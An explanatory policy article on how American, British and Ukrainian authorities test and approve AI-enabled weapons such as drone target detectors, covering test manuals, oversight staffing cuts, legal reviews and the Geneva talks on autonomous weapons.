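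Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. Jack Shanahan, formerly of Project Maven, called the 90-day deadline tight. The effect on safeguards will depend on the wording of the new directive.

### What does the Pentagon's test manual add?

The most specific requirements for test data are in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which the department's operational test office issued on December 9, 2024.

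Testers must keep a set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must represent real operations and include examples unlike those used in training (out-of-distribution samples) to show whether the model can cope with changing conditions. Testers are also supposed to expand the set over time.

Test teams have to judge the test data as well as the system's score. Suggested measures include how much the test images differ from the training images, and whether the test images contain the same combinations of features as the place where the system will operate. A test set with many images of snow and of dusk, but none of snow at dusk, would do poorly on the second measure.

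The manual also requires test organisations to help detect data drift, a gradual change in the data a deployed system receives. They must support safeguards against failures, such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier software version. During trials, they examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope.

These rules address several of the problems with detectors, but they leave two large gaps. Each programme decides which weather and terrain to include. The independent data may also be entirely synthetic, although testers must state which data are synthetic and validate their simulations. A detector could therefore pass without being tested in real fog, unless the field trials included some.

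The manual also excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It covers the usual kind of detector, which learns from labelled images, but not the general-purpose models that Vals AI tested on battlefield scenes or the language models that some targeting tools now include.

It is uncertain whether the manual still applies unchanged. It draws part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, and NSPM-11 orders the department to bring related policies into line once the new guidance is issued.

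### Does the Pentagon have enough testers?

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, less than six months after the office issued the manual. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and performed tasks the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

Congress created this office in 1983 so that somebody outside the armed services would judge whether their weapons worked. The cuts leave fewer independent experts to approve test plans and question the results, though they don't directly stop testing, because the services run most of the trials themselves. The office approves plans only for major programmes and others chosen for its oversight, so it may never review the plans for many cheap drones.

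A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggests that other oversight is limited too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

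Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the Pentagon. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles come from a memo that the GAO's Alissa Czyz described as less binding than a department instruction. But Directive 3000.09 also requires monitoring for weapons, so it is worrying when an official doesn't know whether a weapon will be monitored.

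The division that helps projects apply the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. UA.News' *GAO*, citing Defense News, reports that 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. The plan's working council did not meet between the end of 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO that it should address the staffing problem, but officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

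Some of the weaknesses long predate these cuts. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) quotes a GAO official as saying that problems with weapon testing have persisted for 35 years, through many administrations.

Responsibility for testing may soon shift again. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by October 1, 2027. Project Agincourt, the effort to set it up, would assign developmental testing to one Pentagon organisation and operational testing, training and deployment to a military task force, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee's defence bill would also give a new robotics command its own operational test authority.

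Putting testers and users in the same organisation could make trials faster and more realistic. But the commander would then judge weapons that the command was under pressure to field. The services already have their own test agencies, so the arrangement would not be unusual if the independent office still had enough people to check the results. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists early deadlines for career fields, legal authorities and choosing a commander, but none for test standards.

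A separate Senate proposal from 2026 would write test criteria into law and create a repository of incidents. Those criteria would be harder to weaken than criteria in a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. The repository could help testers test for failures that have happened in real use, but only if units notice and report them.

### British rules and Article 36

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They apply to military AI in general, including decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

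The rules put into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Under the principle of reliability, an AI system must perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry must regularly review and test those limits, especially when a system learns or when people use it in a new context. Moving a drone from a dry summer to a wet winter would count as a new context. But the principle, like the American directive, doesn't set an error rate.

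A treaty also requires Britain to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews when it acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

A legal review depends heavily on the tests that come before it. Suppose a drone wrongly marks 1 percent of civilian vehicles as tanks in clear weather and 10 percent in snow. A lawyer who sees only the first figure may approve the drone for places where its use in winter would be unlawful. With both figures, the lawyer could limit approval to clear weather or areas without civilians.

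Article 36 doesn't prescribe any tests or require states to publish their legal reviews of new weapons, and no international body checks those reviews. Only a minority of states are known to conduct them systematically. Reviewers can therefore consider evidence of brittleness if testers have found it, but a legal review is a poor substitute for testing.

### Ukraine's faster route

Ukraine needs new drones quickly because Russian jamming, decoys and camouflage keep changing. Since 2023 it has shortened its approval procedure from many months to weeks. Manufacturers also get feedback directly from front-line units and can change their software between deliveries.

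In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, held a large trial of guided drones. To succeed, a drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without further help from the pilot.

This is a useful test of terminal guidance. A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 50 seconds to catch a vehicle that starts 500 metres ahead and drives away at 10 metres per second. The tracker must follow the vehicle throughout, while the vehicle's apparent size and angle change. A hit also shows that the camera, software and flight controls work together, which a score on recorded images can't show.

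But the distance requirement effectively rules out dense fog. If visibility is 300 metres, a dark vehicle 500 metres away keeps only about 0.15 percent of its contrast, which is less than an 8-bit camera can record. A September trial also can't show how well the tracker works in snow or with a frozen battery, so the same drone would need another trial in winter.

Because the pilot chooses the target, a tracker could also pass without recognising civilians, even if it couldn't tell an armoured vehicle from an ambulance. That may be acceptable when a pilot has identified a tank on an empty road, but on a busy road the tracker could switch to a civilian vehicle that passes in front of the tank. Testers could check for this cheaply by having an ordinary van cross the target's path during the final approach.

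### Speed or rigour?

Supporters of faster approval argue that soldiers at a base with no working defence against drones may die while officials complete the paperwork. Large American programmes are also slow. In June 2025, the GAO found that 79 major defence programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. A detector trained at the start of such a programme would be outdated by the end.

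Hegseth applied this argument to defences against drones in a memo he signed on September 28, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim approval before the remaining documentation is finished. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had reissued the memo, so some details may have changed.

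The memo also directs officials to accept test results from other parts of the government, and bars repeat safety reviews of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This makes sense for a radio that works the same everywhere, but for a camera-based system, officials would have to treat a different climate as a material change, or a successful test in Arizona could count as evidence for a base in Norway.

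In a letter to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an allied country might respond by restricting American bases or flights. He added that an enemy could provoke such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. These are predictions, but the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that recognition errors can kill allies even with a crew in control.

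Fast field testing is easiest to justify when users can see and report the errors. If a pilot watches a guided drone miss a tank, the developer can use the video to fix the software within days. An autonomous drone out of radio contact provides no such feedback. Fast field testing is therefore a reasonable way to improve terminal guidance against military vehicles, but a poor way to find out whether a weapon recognises civilians or surrender.

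Approval can be faster without skipping tests. Officials could first approve a weapon for use on clear days, then extend the approval to fog or snow after testers have measured its performance in those conditions. Interim approvals could work this way if commanders respected the limits.

### The Geneva talks

International law may eventually include more specific rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which regulates weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), they agreed to work on proposals for two more years and left open whether the resulting rules would be binding.

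Nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, and the ICRC wanted a draft within a year. Arms-producing states including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a few opponents can block what most others want.

In 2019 the states in these talks agreed on non-binding principles, including that risk assessments and steps to reduce risk should be part of a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment. They also restated the duty to conduct legal reviews. The principles don't define a realistic test or specify how predictable a weapon must be.

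A new agreement could require states to test a weapon in the weather, terrain and civilian surroundings where they plan to use it. The United States might accept this more readily than a ban, because its own directive already requires realistic testing and further tests when conditions change. Checking compliance would be harder, since states would have to share test results that an enemy could use to learn when the weapons fail.
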